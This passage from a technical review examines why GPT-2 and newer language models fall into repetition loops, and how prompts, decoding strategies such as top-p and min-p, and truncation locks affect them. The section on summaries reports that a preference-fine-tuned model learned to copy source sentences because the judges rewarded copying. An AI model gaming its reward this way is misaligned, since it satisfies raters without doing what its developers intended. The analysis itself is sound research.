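The paper's random samples show both a gain and a loss in content. In one excerpt, a woman checks whether anyone is following her. The original model continued with "There were no signs of anyone." The descriptive fine-tuned model continued with "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight," which is more vivid but names a character who doesn't appear in the excerpt.

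The positive copy was less varied than the original model. The paper prints nine continuations from each, for three different excerpts, and seven of the positive copy's contain a smile, compared with none of the original's. Each of the positive copy's texts reads well by itself, so the pattern is noticeable only across several. Nine samples are too few for a reliable rate, but Self-BLEU measures this kind of sameness between outputs.

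#### Summaries

The second set of tasks was to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 comparisons for each main model. This time, judges compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, and they preferred the fine-tuned model's summary for 91% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The table, which uses figures from OpenAI's summary, shows how the fine-tuned model achieved this.

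| Model | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base GPT-2 Large | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on preferences | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

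The model fine-tuned on preferences copied nearly every sentence of its news summaries from the source. It repeated very little within a summary, so seq-rep-4 would not reveal the copying.

Copying is less of a problem in a summary than in a story, because a well-chosen sentence from the source can state the main point and is usually true. Base GPT-2 wrote new sentences, but they did not make its summaries more informative, because most of the summaries contained claims that the source did not support.

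The judges' preferences are weaker evidence of quality. They chose the copying model over summaries written by people for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They liked a program that returned the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with these choices and suspected that the judges were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The instructions had told them to penalise false statements but not copying. The model learned to produce what the judges rewarded, which was only partly what the researchers wanted.

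### Newer base and fine-tuned models

Research since 2025 has mostly studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. This research focuses mainly on the loss of variety between outputs rather than on loops. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this loss in small models, using the same WritingPrompts collection but only prompts with at least 50 human stories. Those stories provide a human baseline for variety on each prompt, which See and colleagues did not have. The study also proposes a decoding strategy to restore some of the lost variety.

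*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of generated and human texts. A base model, Llama 3.1, matched the human texts best overall. Decoding also mattered, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, when used to continue text, did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0.

A fine-tuned model often differs from its base in several ways at once because developers train it in stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the stages by testing 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, all descended from one base. Some versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the paper also tests these with the reasoning switched off to separate the effect of the format from that of the changed weights. The comparisons of raw and fine-tuned GPT-2 lack that control.

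*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) finds that base and instruction-tuned models process repeated items in their input differently. This difference could affect how easily a loop sustains itself, but the finding doesn't show how often either kind of model falls into loops.

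## Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt leaves GPT-2's weights and decoding strategy the same, and with greedy decoding it rarely prevents loops. About 93% of the web-page openings that Chiang and Chen gave GPT-2 led to a loop, so replacing one such opening with another will usually produce a different loop. The best-supported change is to remove repeated text from the prompt, because GPT-2 tends to copy it.

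### Topic

GPT-2's copying doesn't depend on what a sentence means, so text on any topic can loop once a sentence has been repeated. The topic could still affect how soon that happens.

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared continuations by GPT-2 XL of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. Every prompt was 32 tokens long, and the continuations ran to at most 256 tokens. Their diversity score multiplies the shares of n-grams that are not repeats:

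diversity = (1 − seq-rep-2) × (1 − seq-rep-3) × (1 − seq-rep-4)

| Prompts | Greedy | Top-k, k = 50 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 3.55% | 91.56% | 93.54% |
| Wikipedia | 1.77% | 87.49% | 92.16% |
| Stories | 0.86% | 91.22% | 94.50% |

Changing the kind of text moved the score by about 4 points at most, while switching from greedy decoding to top-k moved it by at least 85. The score understates the prompt's effect under greedy decoding, because multiplying three small shares brings all the greedy scores close to zero. Their cube roots suggest that roughly 67% of n-grams were repeats for news and 80% for stories, compared with 3% to 4% for all three kinds of text under top-k. Greedy decoding produced highly repetitive text for all three.

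Stories were the most repetitive of the three collections under greedy decoding but the least repetitive under top-p. A ranking of topics under one decoding strategy therefore may not hold under another. The collections also differ in style, so the results don't isolate the effect of topic.

### Length

A longer prompt could help by giving GPT-2 more specific material to continue, or hurt by giving it more text to copy. No published experiment appears to change only the length of GPT-2's prompt and count how often the output loops.

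*The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) suggests that very simple prompts may worsen GPT-2's repetition and run-on sentences. In that study, 79 of 500 sentences from unmodified GPT-2 had not ended after 40 tokens. The paper proposes longer prompts as a possible remedy but leaves testing them to later work.

A longer prompt is not enough to prevent repetition. Dong and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large five sentences of context, and it still often repeated whole sentences. They also found that the model's attention to each prompt sentence changed far less from one generated sentence to the next when the two generated sentences were identical. This suggests that a detailed prompt does little to prevent repetition if the model keeps using it in the same way, although repeating a sentence could itself cause the similar attention.

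Adding detail to the prompt may not make the output more informative either. Duval and colleagues found that raw GPT-2 made little use of a summary, keywords and names in its prompt. A prompt of any length also eventually drops out of GPT-2's input window.

### Format

The format of a prompt affects what kind of document GPT-2 produces. For example, the "TL;DR:" label led it to produce summaries. Lists, tables and records repeat their labels and punctuation, which gives the copying heads more matches than ordinary paragraphs do. We would therefore expect more loops in structured text.

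The closest evidence from GPT-2 comes from tests by Yao and colleagues, in which the unmodified GPT-2 Small scored higher for repetition on requests for lists than on factual questions. However, their score counts repeats of single tokens, and even a good list contains some.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, counted loops in two newer models. They used 12 prompts for prose and 24 for structured output, such as tables, logs and JSON (a common format for data records), and generated 15 samples of up to 3,000 tokens from each prompt. They counted an output as looping if a span of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and the copies covered at least 60 tokens in total.

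| Model | Prose prompts | Structured prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 16.1% |

Each model used its developers' recommended sampling settings for both kinds of prompt, so decoding can't explain the difference. But the prompts asked for different content, so format may not be the only cause. Asking for prose would probably reduce loops in these models, but Llama's 7.2% shows that it doesn't always prevent them.

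### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can contain several worked examples, such as questions with their answers, before the case the model has to complete. This suits GPT-2, which can continue a pattern without having learned to follow instructions. However, GPT-2 may also copy the wording of the examples. Examples that share a layout but differ in wording should be safer than near-identical ones, though no published study appears to have tested this by counting loops in GPT-2.

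In the extreme case, where the prompt contained only two copies of the same span, the three Pythia models that Mahaut and Franzon tested looped 100% of the time. Ordinary sentence openings led to loops 98.9% of the time in the smallest model and about 83% of the time in the other two. The repeated spans came from the models' own loops, so the 100% rate doesn't necessarily apply to every repeated sentence.

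Top-p sampling also broke fewer loops as Mahaut and Franzon added copies of an example to the prompt. In one case, the prompt repeated a notice offering a film as a free download, and the model continued with the same notice at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. When the model had reached the same loop from an ordinary prompt, sampling with p = 0.6 produced a new sentence about superhero films.

### An instruction not to repeat

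GPT-2 might continue "Do not repeat yourself" with more writing advice instead of obeying it. No published study appears to have measured how such an instruction affects GPT-2's loops, but it has had little effect even on some models trained to follow instructions.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six such models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's range of sizes. The models wrote short commands for software tools, such as a command to look up a contact. Gumaan put a failed command and its error message in the context, then measured the log-probability that the model would write the same command again.

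On two of the models, an instruction not to repeat failed commands changed this log-probability by an average of +0.07 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.21). This is a 7% rise in probability, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Gumaan also let one model with 0.5 billion parameters choose its own commands in 24 tasks. Exact repeats made up 31% of its failed commands without the instruction and 24% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model completed 42% of the tasks without the instruction and 58% with it, so the instruction seems to have helped in some way other than preventing repeats.

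A larger model can also fail to follow such instructions. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read and write single bytes. The model did not follow the style guide in its standing instructions, and 46% of its answers contained a repeated 8-gram. Its developers concluded that prompting was ineffective and tried further training instead.

### Removing repeated text

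GPT-2 should copy less if the prompt contains less repeated text. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) took passages of 10 to 570 words from spoken stories and repeated each one up to 15 times, as far as GPT-2's 1,024-token limit allowed. After only a few copies, GPT-2 predicted the passages almost perfectly.

Removing extra copies of a sentence from the prompt could help considerably. In Chiang and Chen's test, GPT-2's continuations resembled a sentence far less when the prompt contained it once instead of three times.

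Under greedy decoding, deleting a loop that GPT-2 has written and starting again from the same prompt produces the same loop, because the model receives the same input. Gumaan observed this effect with the tool commands, where deleting each failed command before the next attempt raised the share of exact repeats from 31% to 80%.

Replacing the failed command with a short description of the failure worked much better. It lowered the log-probability of the same command by an average of 13.22 across the six models, equivalent to making the command about 550,000 times less likely. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well on the two models tested with it, so the benefit came from removing the command's text. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model generated its own commands, the description lowered exact repeats from 31% to 16%, although 24 tasks were too few to rule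 out chance.

Gumaan concludes that the new context must differ from the old one by something other than the failed action. For GPT-2, this suggests cutting out the loop and rewriting or adding a sentence before continuing with greedy decoding. With sampling, a second attempt can differ even if the prompt stays the same.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal while the model is writing. It detects a loop, then deletes the repeated blocks from the model's stored record of earlier tokens. It keeps the beginning of the prompt and a small selection of the remaining text, so the model doesn't return to exactly the same context. Under greedy decoding, this cut the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. The tests used prompts designed to cause loops and models newer than GPT-2, so the drop may differ for GPT-2 on ordinary prompts.

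### One prefix, opposite effects

A prompt that reduces repetition in one model may increase it in another. Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, using the argmax map from the census of 17 models. The map applies greedy decoding to the last two tokens. Zúñiga added a fixed prefix, nine tokens from a table of contents, before those two tokens at every step. The table shows the share of runs that ended at a fixed point, a single repeating token.

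| Model | No prefix | Nine-token prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 21% | 98% |
| Minerva-3B-base | 33% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M (deduplicated data) | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 51% | 0% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57% | 1% |

The prefix moved four models away from fixed points and two towards them. It lowered Qwen1.5-1.8B to zero, but a second prefix from the same source raised that model to 98%.

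Prefix length did not explain whether the rate rose or fell. One model's rate fell from 95% with no prefix to about 1% with a single start-of-text token. It then rose to 100% with nine tokens of prose and fell to zero with nine tokens of chat formatting. Vera Zúñiga tried several other explanations based on the text or the model, and each failed when the tests included more texts or models.

These figures don't measure how often generated text loops. The prefix had a weaker effect on five of the six models when the recent text was four tokens long instead of two, and at 16 tokens most of the models had no fixed points left to affect. A fall to zero isn't necessarily an improvement, because a run that avoids a fixed point still ends in a longer cycle.

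None of the six models was GPT-2, but Vera Zúñiga cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which the same ordering of worked examples gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another. The study measured accuracy rather than repetition, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt on the exact version of GPT-2 that will use it.

### Testing prompts and decoding together

A crossed test compares the effects of prompts and decoding strategies by running every prompt with every strategy. For GPT-2, one could take 100 story openings and write each as a paragraph and as a list of the same facts, keeping model size and output length fixed. Each version needs only one output under greedy decoding but many under sampling.

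Suppose the test gave these invented loop rates:

| Prompt | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph | 90% | 1% |
| List | 96% | 9% |

Switching from greedy decoding to top-p lowers the rate of loops by 89 percentage points for paragraphs and 87 for lists. Switching from lists to paragraphs lowers it by 6 points with greedy decoding and 8 with top-p. Decoding has a much larger effect, but someone who already uses top-p could still cut loops from 9% to 1% by changing the prompt.

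*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test on GPT-4o-mini, a newer chat model. The model repeatedly rephrased a text, using one of two prompts with either greedy decoding or sampling. Sampling produced many more different sentences than greedy decoding, while changing the prompt made less difference. But the two prompts were versions of the same request, so the test provides little evidence about larger changes.

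Prompts may influence content more than loops. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per model for each prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% of the variation in their number. They did not compare decoding strategies, and base GPT-2 may respond less to such requests.

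Differences between repeated samples from the same model and prompt accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. Haase and colleagues therefore warn that researchers who compare single samples can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

The same problem arises when a new prompt produces no loops in a short test. If the true loop rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r)^n. With 20 samples and a true rate of 14%, that chance is about 5%, so 20 samples without a loop are still compatible with a rate of about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

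| Samples without a loop | Highest rate still compatible |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

*One Byte, One Token* reports that the original model, before its conversion to bytes, did not repeat itself in a set of three samples on a long task in Chinese, but did so twice in a set of ten. The paper recommends at least ten samples, which is enough to reveal a frequent fault but not to show that a prompt has removed a rare one. All the samples in such a test also come from one prompt, so even 300 clean outputs do not measure the loop rate for other prompts.

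## Changing how the next token is chosen

Changing the decoding strategy can cut the share of GPT-2 outputs that loop from about three-quarters to well under 1%, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. The strategies that achieve this sometimes choose less probable tokens, and too many of those make the text incoherent. Loops rarely start under top-p sampling, but it can make a loop that has already started impossible to leave.

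### How often each strategy loops

The main evidence on the released model comes from Holtzman and colleagues. They took web pages held out from GPT-2's training data and prompted GPT-2 Large with the first paragraph of each, cut to at most 40 tokens. For each strategy they generated 5,000 continuations, each ending at the end-of-text token or after 200 tokens. As before, a continuation counts as looping if it ends with at least three copies of a phrase. In the table, perplexity is computed with GPT-2 Large, and a higher HUSE score means the text is closer to human text.

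| Strategy | Looping outputs | Perplexity | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | not given |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | not given |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.79 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 |
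| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | not applicable |

Of 5,000 texts, 11 looped with plain sampling (0.22%) and 18 with top-p (0.36%), a difference that chance could explain. Top-k with k = 40 produced 39 looping texts, clearly more than the 14 in human writing, but looping was still rare.

Temperature made a much larger difference. Adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k with k = 40, a common combination at the time, produced eleven times as many loops. At that temperature, a token ten times as probable as another becomes about 27 times as probable, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues found that every sampling method produces loops if its setting is low enough.

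### Why wide beams look better than they are

Beam search with a width of 16 produced loops less than half as often as greedy decoding, but its text had slightly lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable. Outputs got steadily shorter as the beam widened, and Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the drop in loops to this. The text had about the same number of different three-token sequences at every width, far fewer than human text.

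A randomized version of beam search produced loops in only 0.32% of outputs at the same beam width. Its text had a perplexity of 19.20, so the randomness that removed most of the loops also made the text much less predictable than human writing.

### What sampling costs in coherence

Plain sampling produced the fewest loops, but its text had nearly twice the perplexity of human text. Given the prompt about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote that they were "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted a professor whose remarks made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that each odd token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

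HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. For each strategy, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then labeled each text as generated or human, using only the text's rating and the probability the model gave it. A score near 1 means the classifier could barely tell the two apart, and a score near 0 means it nearly always could.

The low score for top-k with k = 40 therefore doesn't show that readers disliked its text, because the classifier could have recognised the text by its high probability alone. The scores for top-k and top-p also come from slightly altered versions of those methods. Both methods normally assign zero probability to any text containing an excluded token, which would have made human texts trivial to identify. To avoid this, the researchers mixed 10% of the model's original distribution back in before generating the texts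 for this test.

Zhang and colleagues collected more than 38,000 paired ratings, also on GPT-2 Large. They tested temperature, top-k, top-p and a method of their own at five settings each, and compared the methods at equal diversity, measured by entropy. Plain sampling was the most diverse and received the lowest ratings. At the same diversity, temperature, top-k and top-p received similar ratings except at strict settings, where top-p was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature.

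This suggests that how strictly one samples usually matters more than which of these methods one uses. But the continuations were only 30 tokens long, which is too short for most loops to appear. A strict setting that raters liked could still lead to repetition in a longer text.

### One curve for several strategies

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, measured the tradeoff between repetition and incoherence in text from GPT-2 Small. They generated 200-token texts with several strategies and plotted the share of repeated tokens against the average surprisal per token. The results for top-k, top-p and different temperatures all lay on the same curve, with repetition falling as surprisal rose. Repeats of longer sequences almost disappeared above roughly 2.5 to 3 bits per token, but single words still recurred, as they do in any text.

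On this evidence, these strategies reduce repetition mainly by allowing more surprising tokens. GPT-2 XL's text was slightly less repetitive than GPT-2 Small's at the same surprisal, so the choice of model also has some effect.

A setting that works for a short text can fail in a longer one. When Basu and colleagues generated 900 tokens with a low k or p, the average surprisal kept falling as the text went on. They call this the *boredom trap*. With a high k or p, surprisal kept rising, which they call the *confusion trap*. In one sample with p = 0.4, GPT-2 wrote a plausible paragraph about Alan Turing and then kept returning to "the algorithm used by the Kriegsmarine's famous E-2". Surprisal in that sample averaged 1.5 bits per token. A sample with p = 1 averaged 6.3 bits and drifted from cryptography to Birmingham police and extradition to Bavaria.

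**Mirostat**, the method they propose, adjusts k after every token to keep the average surprisal near a chosen target:

1. Estimate how steeply the token probabilities fall from the most probable token downwards.
2. Use that estimate and a running surprisal limit, initially twice the target, to calculate k.
3. Draw a token from the k most probable ones and measure its surprisal.
4. Raise the limit if the token was less surprising than the target, or lower it if the token was more surprising.

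When a loop begins, surprisal falls and Mirostat responds by allowing a wider choice of tokens. It can't prevent repetition if the target surprisal is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, one printed sample immediately repeats the statement that cryptographers from a naval intelligence centre would conduct a project.

To find a good target, the researchers asked 43 people to rate continuations of one passage whose average surprisal was 2.5, 3, 4 or 5 bits. The continuations at 3 bits received the best ratings for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half of the raters took them for human writing. Top-p texts with the same surprisal received similar ratings, so Mirostat's advantage is reaching the target without trial and error. One human passage the researchers analysed averaged about 5.3 bits, so the target raters preferred may still produce text more predictable than human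 writing.

### How long a loop survives

The rates above show how often texts end in loops, but not how hard a loop is to leave. Chen and Wang calculate this from the model's probabilities. While the model stays in a loop, the context is completely determined. It consists of the prompt, a known number of copies of the repeated span, and the beginning of the next copy. The token that would continue the loop therefore has one definite probability at each position. If the span has L tokens, the chance of completing one more copy is

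Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

where each q is the probability of the loop's next token after the decoding strategy has made its changes. The chance of completing m more copies is the product of the Q values for those copies:

P(at least m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_m

Suppose a repeating span has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The chance of another full copy is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the chance of ten more is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the probabilities stayed the same, the loop would continue for an average of about 9.5 more copies.

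In a real loop, the probabilities of the repeated tokens usually rise, because each repetition makes the next more likely. If each token has probability 0.999, the chance of ten more copies of a ten-token phrase is about 0.90. Plain sampling will certainly leave a loop eventually if the chance of leaving at each copy stays above some fixed minimum. But if that chance shrinks so fast that its sum over all future copies is finite, the model may never leave.

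The formula lets researchers calculate survival probabilities without waiting for loops to occur. They can write the copies into the context and get every probability from one pass through the network. In one check, the formula gave a survival probability of 0.786, while sampling gave 0.789, with a margin of 0.013.

### How truncation locks a loop

Truncation, the removal of low-probability tokens before the draw, can raise the loop token's probability to exactly 1. Chen and Wang call this state a lock. If the loop token alone has a probability of p or more, top-p sampling keeps no other token, and rescaling turns its probability into 1. If its probability is below p, at least one other token remains, so the model can still leave. For any p above 0.5, top-p therefore locks a position exactly when

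q ≥ p

where q is the loop token's probability before truncation.

If GPT-2 is repeating a ten-token span and each token in it has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling has a 0.60 chance of producing another copy and only a 0.006 chance of producing ten more in a row. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, both chances are 1, because top-p removes the 5% of probability that would have ended the loop.

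Sampling can break the repetition if even one of the repeated tokens is less probable than the rest. If one of the ten repeated tokens has a probability of 0.85 and the next most likely token has 0.08, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps both. The chance of another copy is 0.85/0.93, or about 0.91, and the chance of ten more in a row is about 0.41.

Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop token is the most probable one. Top-k sampling with k of at least 2 can't lock a position by itself because it always keeps at least one other token. However, applying top-k before top-p can make a lock more likely, because discarding the less probable tokens and rescaling the rest increases the loop token's probability.

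A low temperature also makes top-p lock sooner if the program applies the temperature first. At temperature 0.7 with p = 0.9, a loop token with an original probability of 0.823 is already enough for a lock:

(0.823 ÷ 0.177)^(1/0.7) ≈ 9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9

Chen and Wang tested these conditions on eleven models released since 2024, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they took 150 spans, mostly English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, with some hand-written dialogue, list items and code. They repeated each span up to 200 times and counted it as locked if every token in the last ten measured copies was locked. The table shows the four models that locked least often under top-p. *Min-p*, another truncation method, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

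| Model | Plain sampling | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Top-p, p = 0.9, temperature 0.7 | Min-p, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 88% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The other seven models locked on at least 99% of spans under every setting except plain sampling, which never produced a lock in any model. A lock usually takes several copies to form. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for half of the Wikipedia sentences to reach a probability of at least 0.9 at every position.

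These percentages come from spans the researchers had already repeated many times. They don't measure how often a model starts a loop or how often its loops last long enough to lock.

### Repeated text in GPT-2's prompt

Hewitt and colleagues had found the same side effect in 2022 in GPT-2, which was not one of the eleven models. When they gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that repeated the phrase "The feeling!", top-p allowed only the token that continued the pattern.

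They also tested how well all four sizes of GPT-2 recover from repetition. They took the first 35 words of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. The prompt about the rapper Jay-Z, for example, ended with repetitions of "and media proprietor". Each model wrote five continuations of each prompt, and the table shows the share that kept repeating.

| Strategy | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
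| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-p | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
| Typical sampling | 51% | 61% | 56% | 37% |
| Eta sampling | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |
| Epsilon sampling | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |

Hewitt and colleagues used top-p with p = 0.95 for GPT-2 Large, as did Holtzman and colleagues, who found that only 0.36% of outputs looped. The two studies define repetition differently, since Hewitt and colleagues counted any output with very low average surprisal, but the gap between 0.36% and 47% is far too large for the definitions to explain. With top-p, GPT-2 rarely starts looping from an ordinary prompt, but it often keeps looping once it has started.

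**Epsilon sampling** keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold ε. **Eta sampling** lowers the threshold when many tokens are plausible:

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

H is the entropy of the distribution, calculated with natural logarithms. With ε = 0.0009, the second term takes effect only when the distribution is at least as spread out as one with 33 equally probable tokens. Epsilon sampling lacks this adjustment, so it removes too many tokens after a beginning such as "The", which many different words can follow.

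In a loop, eta sampling can choose a token that breaks the repetition if that token's probability is above the threshold, which is at most 0.09% with this setting. Suppose the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.97 and another token has 0.02. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the first token, while eta sampling keeps both. Eta sampling can still force the loop to continue if every other token falls below the threshold, and a token it keeps with a 2% chance will rarely be chosen.

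In ordinary use, eta sampling and top-p sampling scored almost the same on MAUVE, which compares a collection of texts with human-written ones. But people who saw the beginning and end of long documents by GPT-2 Large preferred the eta sampling ending in 53% of comparisons and the top-p ending in 40%.

### Loops that continue without a lock

A loop can also last until the length limit even when the model could still choose a token that would end it. Chen and Wang tested this with their 24 prompts for structured output, such as tables and logs. The table shows how many of each model's 360 outputs looped until the 3,000-token limit.

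| Sampling settings | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation made locks impossible but prevented only 6 of Qwen's 59 loops and 14 of Llama's 54. Raising the temperature to 1 prevented many more. So locks were not the main reason these loops ran to the limit.

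Exits from the repetition were too improbable. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving at the next copy under plain sampling was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B, but only about one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. A 3,000-token limit allows 150 copies of a 20-token span, and at one in 6,300 per copy, the chance of leaving within that limit is about 2%.

The higher temperature also affected how complete the answers were. With the developers' settings, 52.8% of Llama's outputs contained at least 90% of the items the prompt requested. At temperature 1 without truncation, only 23.1% did, although none looped to the limit. Qwen's share rose from 15.0% to 21.4%, so for that model the benefit of fewer loops outweighed the drawbacks of the higher temperature.

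Truncation can also keep a text from ending by excluding the end-of-text token. One remedy Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2020 is to keep that token in the permitted set at every step. The model can then leave a locked loop by ending the text, although the probability of this may again be very low.

### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling for high temperatures. The method multiplies the top token's probability by a chosen fraction and removes every token with a probability below the result. In the earlier example with "door" at 0.40, a fraction of 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.08 and removes only "moon". Nguyen and colleagues recommend fractions between 0.05 and 0.1.

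In one of their examples, the next word in a sentence about rainbows should be "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p truncation raises that probability to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9%.

Min-p can lock a loop even when the other tokens together hold half the probability, because it compares each token separately with the most likely one. With a fraction of 0.1, if the loop token has a probability of 0.5 and every other token is below 0.05, min-p keeps only the loop token. Top-p with p = 0.9 would keep many tokens there. This helps explain why min-p locked more spans than top-p on all four models in the lock table.

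Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On school mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.42% with min-p and 0.68% with top-p. However, top-p had the best score in that comparison, 36.09% at temperature 0.7, where min-p scored 35.18%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and rejected the conclusion. They found that the original report of the human study had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. The statistical test had also pooled all the settings, including top-p at p = 0.1, which made top-p look much worse.

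In separate tests of the remaining settings, min-p scored significantly higher in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 of 12 after a correction for the number of tests. On the mathematics test, run with many more models and settings, min-p did about as well as the other methods when each had the same number of settings to choose from.

Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores and a second human study, but kept their conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in the new study, min-p beat the other methods only at settings where its own scores were lower than at other settings. The evidence supports using min-p to protect text quality at high temperatures, but doesn't show that it produces better text than a well-chosen top-p setting at an ordinary temperature. Neither side tested GPT-2 or counted loops.

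### Temperature and loops in reasoning models

Loops have become a problem again in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on problems from a secondary-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

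All the models looped at low temperatures, and the loops became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more often. With greedy decoding, one family of models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, although it had learned from the outputs of a larger model that looped in only 4%. The small model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

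Pipis and colleagues infer that loops come partly from imperfect learning, since a student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. They illustrate one mechanism with a small Transformer trained to find its way through a maze-like graph. At a junction with five branches, the training examples took the correct branch with a probability of 0.7 and returned to the start with a probability of 0.3. If the model can't tell which branch is correct, likelihood training spreads the 0.7 evenly:

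0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14 for each branch, compared with 0.3 for returning to the start

Returning is now the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding always returns. Sampling escapes this loop, but the model still hasn't learned which branch to take. In a version of the task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, whereas a perfect learner would need 24.6.

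When the learning errors were small, temperature worked much better. In another version, the correct behaviour was to choose among the five branches at random, but the model slightly favoured the same few on every visit. Greedy decoding kept revisiting those branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Sampling reached it in about 99%, and at temperature 1 the routes were about as long as a perfect learner's.

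At high temperatures, the small reasoning models rarely looped, but their answers were still much longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard a higher temperature as a stopgap when a model has learned a task badly.

The same mechanism could operate in GPT-2, although they did not test it. When a story can continue in many ways, each next token may receive only a small share of the probability. A phrase the model has already written can then become the single most probable choice, even if the new continuations are more probable in total.

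## Penalising or blocking repeats

Before the decoding strategy picks a token, a penalty can lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. This works with greedy decoding as well as sampling, so it can prevent loops without adding randomness. But ordinary writing needs some repetition, and a crude penalty also discourages commas, names and words such as "the".

One step of generation can illustrate most of the methods. Suppose the text so far is "the dog ran home the dog ran", each word is one token, and only three next tokens are possible. "Home" has a logit of 3, "away" has 2 and "the" has 1, giving probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Choosing "home" would continue a loop, while choosing "the" would only reuse a common word, as in "ran the race".

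### Blocking repeated sequences

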